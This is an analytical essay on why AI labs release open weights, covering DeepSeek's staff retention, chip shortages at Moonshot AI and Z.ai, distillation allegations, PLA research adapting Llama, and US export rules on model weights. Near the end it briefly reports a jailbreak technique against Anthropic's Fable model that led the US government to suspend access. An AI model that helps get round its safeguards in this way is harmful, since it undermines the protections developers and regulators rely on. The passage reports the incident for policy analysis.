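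Departures then seem to have become rare, most likely because of money. DeepSeek's first outside funding round raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), according to Sinocism (2026). Liang personally contributed 20 billion yuan of it. Employees have stock options, and 冯 reports that senior staff hold many. By November a second round had valued the company at more than 500 billion yuan, although it employed only a few hundred people. If options over just 1% of the company were shared equally among 500 employees, each would have about 10 million yuan ($1.5 million).

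DeepSeek published its work both before and after the departures, so openness can't explain why the departures stopped. The new funding and options might, since they came at about that time. Liang had also told investors that he would not compromise on the team's stability, which may have discouraged them from funding employees who wanted to leave. However, 冯 relies on news reports of departures rather than staff records, and notes that turnover among the core researchers had never been especially high.

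Lin Junyang's departure from Alibaba is harder to interpret. Lin led Qwen while it became the model family with the most derivatives, which must have helped in finding investors. But 冯's list of people who left large Chinese AI companies in 2026 to found their own also includes staff from ByteDance and Tencent, some of whom had worked on consumer products. AI start-ups could reach valuations of billions of yuan very quickly that year, and a headhunter told 冯 that before deciding whether to resign, senior employees were asking investors what they might be worth. Under those conditions, open and closed labs could both expect to lose people.

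By May 2025, 11 of the first Llama paper's 14 authors had already left Meta, all of them while the company was still publishing the weights of its best models. Lample and Lacroix left within months of the paper's release and co-founded Mistral, which raised about €105 million in June 2023, before it had a product. Lerner and Tirole noticed the same pattern in the software industry, where the founders of Sun, Netscape and Red Hat had first shown their talent in open-source work. Mistral also published weights, so its founders may well have valued openness, but they didn't need to stay at Meta to practice it.

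Meta also had to pay very high salaries, even while Llama's weights were free. During its 2025 hiring drive, it reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years, according to Schneier on Security's *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future* (2026). Even if openness had reduced that offer by 20%, Meta would still have been paying $200 million. OpenAI and Anthropic had built leading research teams while keeping the weights of their best models private.

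DeepSeek's hiring is also changing. In June 2026 it announced that it wanted to at least double the size of every department (Hale, 2026, *'Humanity now stands on the eve of AGI'*). It advertised 33 types of job and was later urgently looking for product managers and designers. Product managers gain little from being credited on a research paper, so the signalling argument applies to a shrinking share of the people DeepSeek needs.

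### Papers and weights

A paper alone can do most of what openness does for a researcher's reputation. OpenAI described GPT-3 in a 2020 paper but kept the weights private and sold access through an API. Several researchers who wrote the paper soon left and raised money to found Anthropic. They were as well placed to do this as the researchers who developed Llama, although nobody outside OpenAI could download GPT-3.

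A paper also names the people responsible for the work. Outsiders can often see who wrote a particular line of an open-source program, but they can't tell from R1's weights which ideas were Guo's. By Lerner and Tirole's reasoning, weights are therefore a much weaker signal of individual talent than code.

Releasing the weights can still make a paper more impressive. Anyone with the hardware can check that the model performs as described, and others can build on it cheaply. R1 is a good example because DeepSeek published its training costs. The team ran 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version made for the Chinese market, for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and another 80 hours to train R1. Preparing examples for the model to learn from took a further 5,000 chip-hours. The published total was $294,000, based on roughly 147,000 chip-hours at a rental price of $2 each.

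The figure covers only the last stage of training, although it became famous as the price of a leading AI model. R1 was built on V3, which DeepSeek estimated had cost about $5.6 million to train, 19 times as much. Neither sum includes salaries, chip purchases or earlier experiments, such as the trials on a smaller model mentioned in *DeepSeek-R1*.

A lab with only the paper would need a comparable base model before it could try the method at full scale. With V3's weights, it could attempt the last stage for a few hundred thousand dollars, though it would have to write its own training code and collect its own data. Publishing the weights as well as the paper therefore lets many more people follow the researchers' work, and Liang had said that researchers get their satisfaction from being followed.

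Releasing weights might plausibly attract staff for this reason, but there is very little evidence that it does. Stern studied biologists, Lerner and Tirole studied programmers, and the recent work on AI researchers measures the effect of conference papers. *Pay and Beyond* (2025) examined what employers offer AI staff besides money, and its list includes parental leave and remote work but not freedom to publish. The most direct evidence about weights is Liang's remark to investors, which is an employer's opinion of what employees feel.

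Stern's method would work here, because many AI researchers receive several offers at once, and some must have chosen between a lab that publishes papers and one that also releases weights. There seems to be no study of the offers they received or accepted. Meta's changes of policy in 2026 might have served as an experiment, but the company was changing its pay, leadership and research plans over the same period.

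DeepSeek is preparing to list its shares in Shanghai, possibly in 2027. Once employees can sell their shares, their stock options will do less to keep them, and it should become easier to see how much they value the other things DeepSeek offers, including open publication.

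## Moonshot AI and Z.ai: whether a shortage of chips leads labs to release weights

DeepSeek could give its models away because a hedge fund paid for them. Moonshot AI and Z.ai, two other Chinese labs, had no such owner and no large business besides their models. Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot in Beijing in 2023 and named its models Kimi. Z.ai, founded in 2019, makes the GLM models and listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 under an earlier name, Knowledge Atlas Technology. Both labs publish the weights of leading models and charge customers for running them. A common explanation for why they publish the weights is that American chip controls left them unable to serve everyone who wanted to use their models, so they let others run the models too.

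### Enough chips to train, too few to serve

This explanation depends on training needing a fixed stock of chips, while inference needs more with every new user. A lab can build up a stock for training by combining chips it bought before the export controls with weaker export versions and Chinese chips. But if it can't keep adding chips for inference, it has to turn customers away. If it publishes the weights, companies in America or Europe can run the model for those customers on hardware the lab isn't allowed to buy.

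Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses a 4-bit number format, according to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. At half a byte each, the parameters fill 1.4 terabytes. The Nvidia H800 chips that DeepSeek used hold 80 gigabytes each, so one copy of K3 needs at least 18 of them for its parameters alone. It also needs working memory, which grows with the length of users' conversations. K3 uses only 104 billion parameters at a time, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's page on Hugging Face. This reduces the computation but not the memory needed, because different tokens use different parameters and all of them must stay in memory. The 512 chips on which DeepSeek trained R1 could hold only 28 copies of K3.

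A chip shortage alone doesn't give a lab a reason to publish its weights. A lab that could serve only a tenth of its customers could keep its weights secret and raise its price until only a tenth remained. It could also let a foreign cloud company run the model under a private contract, as Anthropic does with Amazon and OpenAI does with Microsoft. A lab that is short of chips loses less by publishing, because it couldn't have served some of the customers it gives up, but it still needs to gain something. Publishing might appeal to a little-known Chinese lab because foreign companies can start using its model without negotiating a contract.

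### Sold out

Both labs ran short of chips. Z.ai's managers told investors in September 2026 that demand had grown tenfold after the company released GLM-5 in February and had used up nearly all its spare computing power in the week of the launch. The company stopped selling its main product, a subscription for programmers called Coding Plan, according to 吕 (2026), *智谱高管：算力瓶颈缓解，ARR指引上调至30亿美元*, a report in Yicai.

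Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* describes a "computing power panic", with demand still above supply even though the company had raised its API prices by 83% since the end of 2025. Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* reports that by the end of August 2026 the company's average API price had roughly doubled and customers were using more than 40 times as many tokens as in January. The Coding Plan's middle tier rose from 149 to 538 yuan a month, according to Ma (2026) in *Chinese AI firm opens online store to sell coding subscriptions*. Prices and usage usually rise together when demand exceeds capacity, though Z.ai also credited its better models. Companies are willing to tell shareholders about shortages, which imply strong demand, but Z.ai also gave up revenue by stopping sales of its main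 product for about six months, which suggests that the shortage was real.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, a day after Anthropic disabled worldwide access to its most advanced AI, according to RTHK's *Z.ai to use listing cash on AGI push as US gulf closes* (2026). Huxiu's *“偷传数据”风波背后，智谱30亿ARR成色几何？* (2026) reports that about 90% of overseas requests for the model went to other companies because Z.ai lacked the capacity to serve them. The article gives no source for the figure, and Z.ai cannot directly count requests on other companies' machines, so the figure is probably a rough estimate. Some customers may also have chosen another host because it was cheaper or kept their data out of China. Still, the pattern fits the chip-shortage explanation, under which other companies would serve the demand that the lab cannot.

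On 19 July, three days after launching K3, Moonshot said that requests over the previous 48 hours were close to the limit of what its chips could handle, and it stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions, as Cheng describes in *Moonshot AI’s IPO needs a new story after Kimi K3*. It published the weights on 27 July. Moonshot had probably decided to do so before the shortage, because *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026), published on 20 July, already called K3 an open-weight model. It may still have expected a shortage when it made that decision.

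Publishing K3's weights doesn't seem to have solved the problem quickly. In August K3 was missing from the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models run by many companies, although K2.5 and K2.6 had appeared there earlier in the year. Cheng suggests that K3's cost and limited computing capacity held it back. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for K3, compared with $4 for K2.6, according to KrASIA's *Moonshot AI targets August 27 closing for pre-IPO round*. But if foreign hosts had quickly started running K3, OpenRouter could have sent requests to them, and Moonshot's own shortage should not have mattered much. Amazon added K3 to Bedrock only on 18 September, more than seven weeks after the weights came out. K3 is hard for outsiders to run too, because a single copy needs at least 18 older chips. Releasing weights may therefore help a lab least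 with its largest models, which are the hardest for it to serve.

### Whether China had chips to spare

Kotasthane and colleagues call the chip-shortage explanation a myth. They say that Chinese cloud companies had more inference capacity than they could use, and that older chips such as the H800 or Huawei's Ascend 910B can run a finished model well. They attribute DeepSeek's freeze on new registrations in January 2025 to poor planning for a sudden rush of users, not to a shortage of hardware.

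Their source for the spare capacity dates from June 2025, eight months before Z.ai ran out. By 2026 computing capacity was scarcer. Demand for AI computing in China rose 417% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while usable supply rose 128%, according to figures Huxiu cites from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. If demand and supply had been equal a year earlier, demand would have reached 2.3 times supply. Kotasthane and colleagues also mention that Chinese cloud companies were under pressure to raise their prices for AI computing, which is odd if many of their chips were idle.

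Even in 2025, much of the spare capacity may have been unsuitable for running a model the size of K3. Such a model needs chips linked by very fast connections so that they work as one machine. The same number of chips scattered across several half-empty data centres would be almost useless for running it.

Chinese chips have their own limits. Kotasthane and colleagues themselves put the Ascend's inference performance at about 60% of that of Nvidia's H100. Z.ai told shareholders that its main difficulty with Chinese chips was their memory, which was too small and too slow for very long inputs. Its engineers wrote software to get around this and tripled the same hardware's performance. GLM-5.3-Flash, released in August 2026, was the first model that Z.ai served to a very large number of users entirely on Chinese chips. It has 320 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as K3.

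That experience partly supports the Takshashila paper's argument. Z.ai was running more than 100,000 Chinese chips by mid-2026 and said that, for programming work, they were about as cost-effective as mainstream imported ones. So a lab can serve a good model without Nvidia's newest chips, but doing so takes a lot of money and engineering, and Z.ai had not finished that work when its customers arrived in February. Moonshot would also have had to rent any spare chips, quite possibly from a company like Alibaba that had its own models to run.

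Takshashila's second argument is that companies with plenty of chips also release weights. Alibaba, which has more AI chips than anyone else in China, releases the most models, and Meta released Llama without facing export controls. If a shortage of chips were the main reason for releasing weights, companies with many chips would keep theirs closed and labs with few would release theirs, but smaller labs often tried to charge for access first.

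Alibaba and Meta show that a company can have other reasons to publish weights, but a chip shortage may still influence a lab that faces one. Counting releases is misleading because most of Alibaba's are small models that people can run on their own machines, while the shortage matters most for the largest models.

| Model | Developer's supply of chips | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (Meta, 2024) | Ample | Open |
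| Muse Spark (Meta, April 2026) | Ample | Closed |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, June 2026) | Short | Open |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot, July 2026) | Short | Open |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba, August 2026) | Largest in China | Open, for text only |
| Qwen4-Max (Alibaba, November 2026) | Largest in China | Closed |

The two labs short of chips published their largest models, while Alibaba and Meta published some and withheld others. Six models are too few to establish a rule, but this pattern fits the chip-shortage explanation better than Kotasthane and colleagues allow.

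The timing fits the chip-shortage explanation less well. Z.ai was already publishing weights in 2025, but it says its shortage began in February 2026. Knowledge Atlas Technology reported that its capital spending fell by 84% in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with an urgent need for chips, although the company rents much of its computing power and capital spending doesn't include rent. Moonshot kept its models closed in 2024, when it was a much smaller company with no better access to chips.

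If a lab releases weights only because it is short of chips, it should lose interest in doing so once it has enough. In September 2026 Z.ai's managers said that computing power was no longer the main short-term limit on the company's growth, because it had just raised another $5 billion. On the same call they announced contracts with cloud companies in China and abroad, including contracts for overseas clouds to host the open GLM models. They were evidently not planning to close those models soon, although a few months is too short to be sure.

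### Followers and leaders

Yang had given a different explanation in a March 2024 interview quoted by Kotasthane and colleagues. He said that closed models would end up better because closed companies attract the most talent and capital, and that if he had a leading model, publishing it would very likely be irrational. Companies that were behind might publish theirs to stir things up, he said, because "if you don't open-source it, it has no value anyway".

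Buyers who pay for a closed model usually choose the best one, so the fifth-best earns very little. If its developer publishes the weights, it gives up few sales, and the model becomes useful to people who want their own copy or a choice of hosts. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI, has made a similar point about Chinese labs in general: "They cannot win on a closed-source basis, so they share."

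Moonshot released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, in July 2025. Chen's *Chinese unicorn Moonshot launches AI model Kimi K2 in red-hot open-source market* described the release as an attempt to regain attention and keep an edge over rivals such as DeepSeek. The following month, an interviewer asked Yang whether the release reflected a belief in openness or a market strategy, and he said it was a mixture. He said publishing the weights did not help Moonshot improve the base model but could help it find customers. For example, he said, a start-up that wanted to build a legal agent could train K2 further to use its own tools.

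These remarks deserve more weight than a launch announcement because in 2024 Yang had no open release to defend, and his comment about laggards was unflattering to Moonshot, which later released open weights under him. He explained K2 as a way to find customers, and that explanation did not depend on a shortage of chips.

K3 was a harder test of the idea that only followers publish. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) notes that within a day of its launch, K3 displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched web programming leaderboard, the first Chinese model to do so. Moonshot published the weights anyway. But Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that K3 was only fourth on a broader index of AI ability. Moonshot itself ranked K3 below Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 overall, so by its own account it was still a follower.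 It also withheld the weights for the first eleven days, when interest was greatest, although it didn't have enough chips to take full advantage of that period.

Being behind can't fully explain why labs release weights, because Meta's Muse Spark and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max were also behind the best models and stayed closed. A lab that is behind has little enough to lose that it can consider publishing, but it needs another reason to go ahead. For Moonshot and Z.ai, that reason could well be a shortage of chips. The two explanations are hard to separate for these labs, because they were behind and short of chips at the same time, and having too few chips is one reason a lab falls behind.

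### What the models earn

Z.ai's accounts show that customers will pay to use a model they could download. In 2025 its revenue was 724 million yuan (about $100 million), nearly three quarters of it from installing models on customers' own machines. In the first half of 2026 its revenue was 954 million yuan, 86.5% of it from its API and online services. The accounts don't separate open models from closed ones, but for most of that half-year anyone with the hardware could run GLM-5 without paying Z.ai.

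These sales pay for only a small part of the research. The online business had a gross margin of 24.6%, which left 203 million yuan after the cost of serving customers. Z.ai spent 2.13 billion yuan on research and development in the same six months, more than ten times as much, and lost 2.07 billion.

Huxiu reports that Z.ai's annual recurring revenue was $1.6 billion at the end of August. Z.ai calculates this figure by multiplying the latest month's revenue by twelve, which implies about $133 million in August, nearly as much as in the first half of the year. One good month may not be typical of a year, especially just after a company reopens sales of a sold-out product. Li (2026) reports in *Z.ai's next growth engine starts where compute scarcity ends* that the company is aiming for $3 billion by the end of 2026.

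Investors have covered the losses so far. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026) reports that by the end of June the company had spent over 93% of the HK$4.9 billion from its January listing. It was then raising another HK$31.4 billion, about $4 billion, partly to buy or rent computing power.

Moonshot's finances are less clear. It filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing (Osawa, *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*), so most available figures come from people who spoke to reporters. Its annual recurring revenue passed $100 million after the launch of K2.5 (CnTechPost, *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch*, 2026), then reached $200 million in April and $300 million in June. API sales made up more than 70% of revenue (KrASIA, *Moonshot AI targets USD 50 billion valuation ahead of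 Hong Kong IPO*). Releasing K2's weights evidently had not stopped Moonshot from selling access to its models.

Investors valued Moonshot at $50 billion (China Money Network, *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise*, 2026), about 167 times its recurring revenue in June. Its plan to list in Shanghai as well as Hong Kong partly reflected its need for cash, according to Ruberry's *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (2026). But a lack of money probably didn't hold K3 back in July. Moonshot had more than 10 billion yuan at the end of 2025 and raised about $3 billion more between January and May, according to Cheng, who thinks its spending on computing hadn't kept up with demand.

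Both labs have since found a way to earn money from customers they can't serve. Moonshot has been negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google for a share of what they earn from hosting K3. According to Huxiu, it first asked for up to 30%, although people in the industry had regarded 20% as the limit. Moonshot published K3 under its own licence. The cloud companies would have little reason to negotiate if they could sell the model freely, so the licence probably requires large hosts to reach an agreement, as Amazon's licence for Ergo does.

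Suppose a cloud company sells K3's output at Moonshot's price of $15 per million tokens and pays Moonshot 20%. Moonshot gets $3 without using any of its own chips. If it served the customer itself at Z.ai's margin of 24.6%, it would keep $3.69. The difference is small for a lab with plenty of chips, but a lab with none to spare could not otherwise have earned the $3.

Z.ai expected to record its first revenue of this kind in October 2026. In its results for 2025, it said only that it was exploring such partnerships, and it had already been publishing weights for some time. Revenue shares are therefore probably not why it started releasing weights, though they are a good reason to continue.

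Z.ai would rather serve the customers itself. In the September call, its managers estimated that if it spent 30 billion yuan on computing power and used 60% of it for inference, it could bring in 40 billion yuan a year from inference, with a gross margin of up to 80%. This assumes that the inference chips are always busy and everyone pays full price. That margin is more than three times what Z.ai achieved in the first half, so the estimate is best read as a sales pitch, but Z.ai would have no reason to make it if it were happy to leave inference to others.

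In its interim results, Z.ai also gives shareholders a different reason for publishing weights, arguing that open release spreads a model widely enough to bring back feedback from real tasks. This argument is weak for the nine in ten requests that other companies handled, because Z.ai sees those only if the host or the customer shares them. Z.ai also complains in the results of a worldwide shortage of computing power, but it doesn't connect the shortage with its decision to publish.

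### The distillation dispute

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, publicly accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. He wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had done this, but he did not give that information in his post, which Kotasthane and colleagues reproduce. He also alleged that Moonshot had used advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, probably for training. Kratsios said that legitimate distillation had a vital role in making smaller models, but objected to large-scale covert copying of American technology.

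The public evidence is technical and indirect. When people asked K3 what it was, it sometimes answered that it was Claude, Anthropic's model family. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt treated this as evidence that Moonshot had trained K3 on data containing Claude's name. An April 2026 study of how models use tools found that Kimi K2 resembled Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 more closely than some of Anthropic's own models resembled one another.

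A model can learn to call itself Claude by accident, because the internet is full of text that Claude wrote and many people publish datasets made with it. A close resemblance in working habits is harder to explain that way. But the April study was about K2, and a model calling itself Claude doesn't show which version of Claude it learned from. Moonshot's training data probably contained a lot of Claude's output, but the evidence doesn't establish that Moonshot copied Fable, or did so on the scale Kratsios alleged.

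The dispute matters here because cheap imitation makes it less costly to give weights away, partly by reducing what the imitating lab spends. Finding out by trial and error how to make a model good at a task is expensive, and a lab can save much of that cost by training on the answers of a model that is already good at it. It still has to pay for the training, which is expensive for a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. If imitation cuts the cost of a model from $200 million to $80 million, the lab can lose $120 million of profit by publishing the weights and still do as well as a lab that paid the full cost and kept its model closed.

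Imitation also shortens the time during which keeping a model's weights secret is profitable. Suppose that being the only seller of a model brings in an extra $10 million of profit a month. If competitors need a year to catch up, releasing the weights on the first day costs the developer $120 million. If they can catch up in four months by distilling the model, it costs only $40 million. Keeping the weights private doesn't prevent distillation, because a company that sells access to a model has to show customers its output.

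Newcomers seem to be catching up cheaply. Huxiu cites a report by the investment bank Jefferies on a list of the world's 14 leading language models. Four were new in September 2026, from developers in Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States, and some of those developers had raised only about $20 million in total. Huxiu attributes this to distillation, but funding totals don't include any help from governments or parent companies.

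OpenAI and Anthropic face the same imitators but keep their best models closed, because a few months as the only seller of a model are worth far more to them than to Moonshot. At its June rate, Moonshot was taking in $25 million a month. Even if publishing K3 had driven away every customer for four months, Moonshot would have lost $100 million of revenue, about 3% of the $3.5 billion it raised from investors that July.

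## Llama in Chinese military research, and how American law treats published weights

The White House accused Moonshot of secretly copying a closed American model. Chinese researchers could build on Llama without secrecy, because anyone could download it. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) had adapted an early Llama model into a military tool called ChatBIT (Pomfret and Pang, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, 2024).

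In a 2024 paper, six researchers from three institutions described ChatBIT, a Llama model with 13 billion parameters that they fine-tuned on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Two of the institutions belong to the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body. The researchers designed ChatBIT to help gather intelligence and answer military questions. They hoped to use it later for strategic planning, training simulations and command decisions, but did not say whether anyone had put it into service.

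Reuters calls the base model Llama 2 but dates it to February 2023, when Meta released the first Llama. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, also calls it Llama 2 but says it was trained on one trillion tokens, which fits the first Llama. If the base model was the first Llama, the researchers may well have used the leaked copy of a model that Meta had offered only to approved applicants.

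The paper reported that ChatBIT outperformed similar models, including Vicuna-13B, another adaptation of Llama. When asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, for example, ChatBIT correctly described its work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna answered incorrectly. The researchers scored the models with BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. A model can score well on these by learning the vocabulary and style of military writing without improving its military judgement.

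Some press coverage overstated the result. Vicuna had reportedly reached about 90% of GPT-4's performance, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta’s open-source Llama model* applied that figure to ChatBIT in its headline. But beating Vicuna at military questions does not make ChatBIT nearly as good as GPT-4.

Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research at Meta, told Reuters that 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. The comparison is a little unfair, because fine-tuning normally needs far less data than the original training. Still, Pineau had reason to doubt that so few records could add much to a small model's abilities.

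Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, said that any PLA use of its models was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". The company also dismissed the model as outdated, according to Tom's Hardware. Llama's terms prohibited military use and espionage, but Meta could do little to enforce them against a foreign army that already had the weights.

On the Monday after the Reuters report, Meta announced that American national-security agencies and their contractors could use Llama. Fortune (2024) noted that this contradicted the ban on military use in Llama's licence. Meta could make an exception for its own government, but the licence had not prevented PLA researchers from using Llama without permission.

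### What the military papers prove

ChatBIT was one of several such projects. Cheung describes a study from the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state-owned aircraft maker, on jamming enemy radar. Llama 2 chose the overall jamming settings, and smaller programs trained by reinforcement learning reacted from moment to moment. In a simulation, the combination scored 25 to 31% higher. Researchers at Norinco, a state-owned arms company, used Llama 2 to direct simulated forces. A police force in Zhejiang province studied how Llama might summarise reports and classify incidents.

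These papers prove that Chinese military researchers could get Llama and wanted to experiment with it, but they provide little evidence of its military value. A higher score in a simulation the researchers wrote themselves does not show that the method would work against a real radar, and none of the papers shows that a unit in the field used Llama.

The researchers also had alternatives to Llama. Alibaba published a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model in September 2023, months before the ChatBIT paper appeared. Cheung reports that Chinese researchers complained about how little Chinese text Llama was trained on, a problem that a Chinese model would largely have solved.

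Chinese military users later seem to have moved to Chinese models. In February 2025 Norinco unveiled a self-driving military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek's AI. Reuters found about a dozen PLA procurement notices from that year mentioning DeepSeek and one mentioning Qwen. A notice shows only what a military office wanted to buy, but it is better evidence of intended use than a research paper.

Scale AI, an American data company in which Meta later bought a large stake, also adapted Llama for military use. In November 2024 it released Defense Llama, a version of Llama 3 fine-tuned on military doctrine and the laws of war. Scale offered the model only inside secure government systems, for work such as planning operations.

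Armed forces have a practical reason to prefer open weights, because they can run a downloaded model on a network with no internet connection, where no company can see their questions or cut off their access. PLA researchers also wanted small models that could run on equipment near the front, according to Cheung.

In August 2024, *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* raised the question of whether Chinese open models would replace American ones if the American models lost ground. The procurement notices suggest that Chinese models soon replaced American ones within the PLA, even though Llama was still free. Withholding later versions of Llama would therefore probably have made little difference to the PLA.

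### How much computing a download carries

ChatBIT's base model was small, but large models raise more concern about export controls because their weights result from far more computing. The United States can stop a shipment of chips, but a company in another country can run the calculations those chips would have done and publish the resulting weights as a file.

A common rule of thumb puts the computing needed for training at six operations per parameter for every token of training text. Two of the six are the multiplication and addition that the model performs with each parameter when it processes a token. The other four go into working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. For the largest version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, this gives:

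6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

The table compares this with the model behind ChatBIT, assumed here to be the first Llama. The figures are based on an assumed training speed of about 400 trillion useful operations a second for a chip such as Nvidia's H800. The rental price of $2 an hour and the 512 chips come from DeepSeek's account of training R1.

| | ChatBIT's base model | Llama 3.1 405B |
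|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 13 billion | 405 billion |
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| Operations | 7.8 × 10²² | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Time on 512 chips | About 4 days | Nearly 6 years |
| Cost of renting the chips | About $110,000 | About $53 million |

The PLA's researchers therefore saved about four days of computing on a cluster that a Chinese start-up could afford. A lab that downloads Llama 3.1 405B saves almost 500 times as much computing, which would have been hard to obtain in China. These figures leave out failed experiments, data and staff, so the total saving is larger.

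Anyone who downloads the model still needs the hardware to run it. At two bytes each, its 405 billion parameters take up 810 gigabytes, so one copy needs at least eleven chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Reading or generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, a third of what training took per token. Users will have done as much computing as Meta did to train the model once they have run about 47 trillion tokens through it.

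A popular consumer service might reach that total within months, while an intelligence office processing 100 million tokens a day would need more than a thousand years. A chip shortage therefore hinders a company with millions of customers much more than it hinders a military unit with a few hundred analysts.

Adapting a downloaded model can also take little computing. If each of ChatBIT's 100,000 records was 1,000 tokens long, training on them once took a ten-thousandth of the computing that Meta had used to train the base model. Many researchers reduce this further with LoRA, a technique that trains only a small adapter. But teaching a model new skills through reinforcement learning takes many more attempts and chips.

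The file also doesn't help much with building a successor, because it comes without Meta's training data and running Llama 3.1 doesn't turn it into a much larger model. A lab can save work by training a new model on Llama's answers, but it still has to do the computation for that training itself. Anyone who relies on downloads depends on the developer to publish again.

### The published exclusion

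Meta did not need an export licence to publish Llama, even though the download gave Chinese users a model trained on chips that American companies could not freely sell them. The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, do not apply to published material. The relevant rule, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, defines unclassified software or technology as published when the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Books in public libraries and subscriptions open to everyone also count.

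The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and Open Source Software* explains that such material is "not subject to" the regulations. Someone who publishes a model therefore doesn't have to check who downloads it, whereas a chip exporter has to check its customers. The exclusion protects ordinary scientific and technical publishing, and a licence requirement for Chinese readers would achieve little if they could borrow the same information from a library.

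Llama's licence restricted how people could use the model, but the legal test for publication concerns restrictions on redistribution. Users could redistribute Llama if they included its licence. When the Bureau of Industry and Security began to control model weights in January 2025, it treated open-weight models in general as published.

The exclusion has exceptions. BIS still controls some published encryption software, as well as files for making guns on machines such as 3D printers. It could write a similar exception for AI weights. That exception would probably lead to a legal fight over free speech, as encryption controls did in the 1990s. It could prevent only future releases by developers that American law can reach, and would not affect files already on computers around the world.

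### The rule of January 2025

In the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a control on the weights themselves. Its *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) describes the control, which required developers to get a licence before sending abroad the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the rule, lists 18 partner countries and territories, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan. BIS would normally refuse a licence if the recipient was based outside these places and the United States.

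The rule also covered some weights that foreign companies produced in data centres with chips subject to American export controls. An Indian lab that had trained a large enough closed model on Nvidia chips could have needed an American licence to send the weights to a customer in Brazil.

The rule exempted every open-weight model, however powerful. The legal reason, according to *The Parting Blow*, a guide by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, is that published technology falls outside the regulations. BIS also gave a policy reason in the rule, judging that the benefits of letting developers publish weights outweighed the risks for the time being, partly because the best open models were less capable than the best closed ones.

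BIS also exempted any closed model that was no more capable than the best open model, since restricting it would achieve little when anyone could download something as good. The threshold would therefore rise as open models improved, whoever released them, so a Chinese release could have freed American companies to export their closed weights.

Models derived from published weights were exempt too, unless the developer's further training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the computing used to train the most advanced open model, whichever was higher. Without this limit, a company could have avoided the control by starting from a published model and doing nearly all the training itself. ChatBIT's fine-tuning was millions of times below the limit. Llama 3.1 405B would have been outside the rule even if Meta had kept it closed, because its training took less than two-fifths of the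 rule's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

The rule mainly governed where companies kept a model's weights. Its guidelines for approved data centres did not prohibit selling access to a controlled model through an API. A developer could therefore have kept the weights in the United States and still served foreign customers.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI diffusion rule. On 13 May BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). But *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that BIS still had the underlying legal authority to control models, and in June 2026 it used that authority against Anthropic.

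### The order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US government requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could access its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that this included foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

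American export law often treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. In January 2025 BIS made an exception for permanent employees of companies based in the United States and partner countries, but the June order had none. Anthropic could not quickly tell which users were American, so it turned off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

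Anthropic believed that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. It had seen evidence of one narrow technique: asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which Anthropic said other companies' public models could also find. The company supported a government power to block unsafe models, but wanted clear legal procedures and technical evidence. The letter did not explain the concern in detail, so the public record contains mainly Anthropic's side of the dispute.

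The order lasted 18 days. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, after a review in which Anthropic worked with the government.

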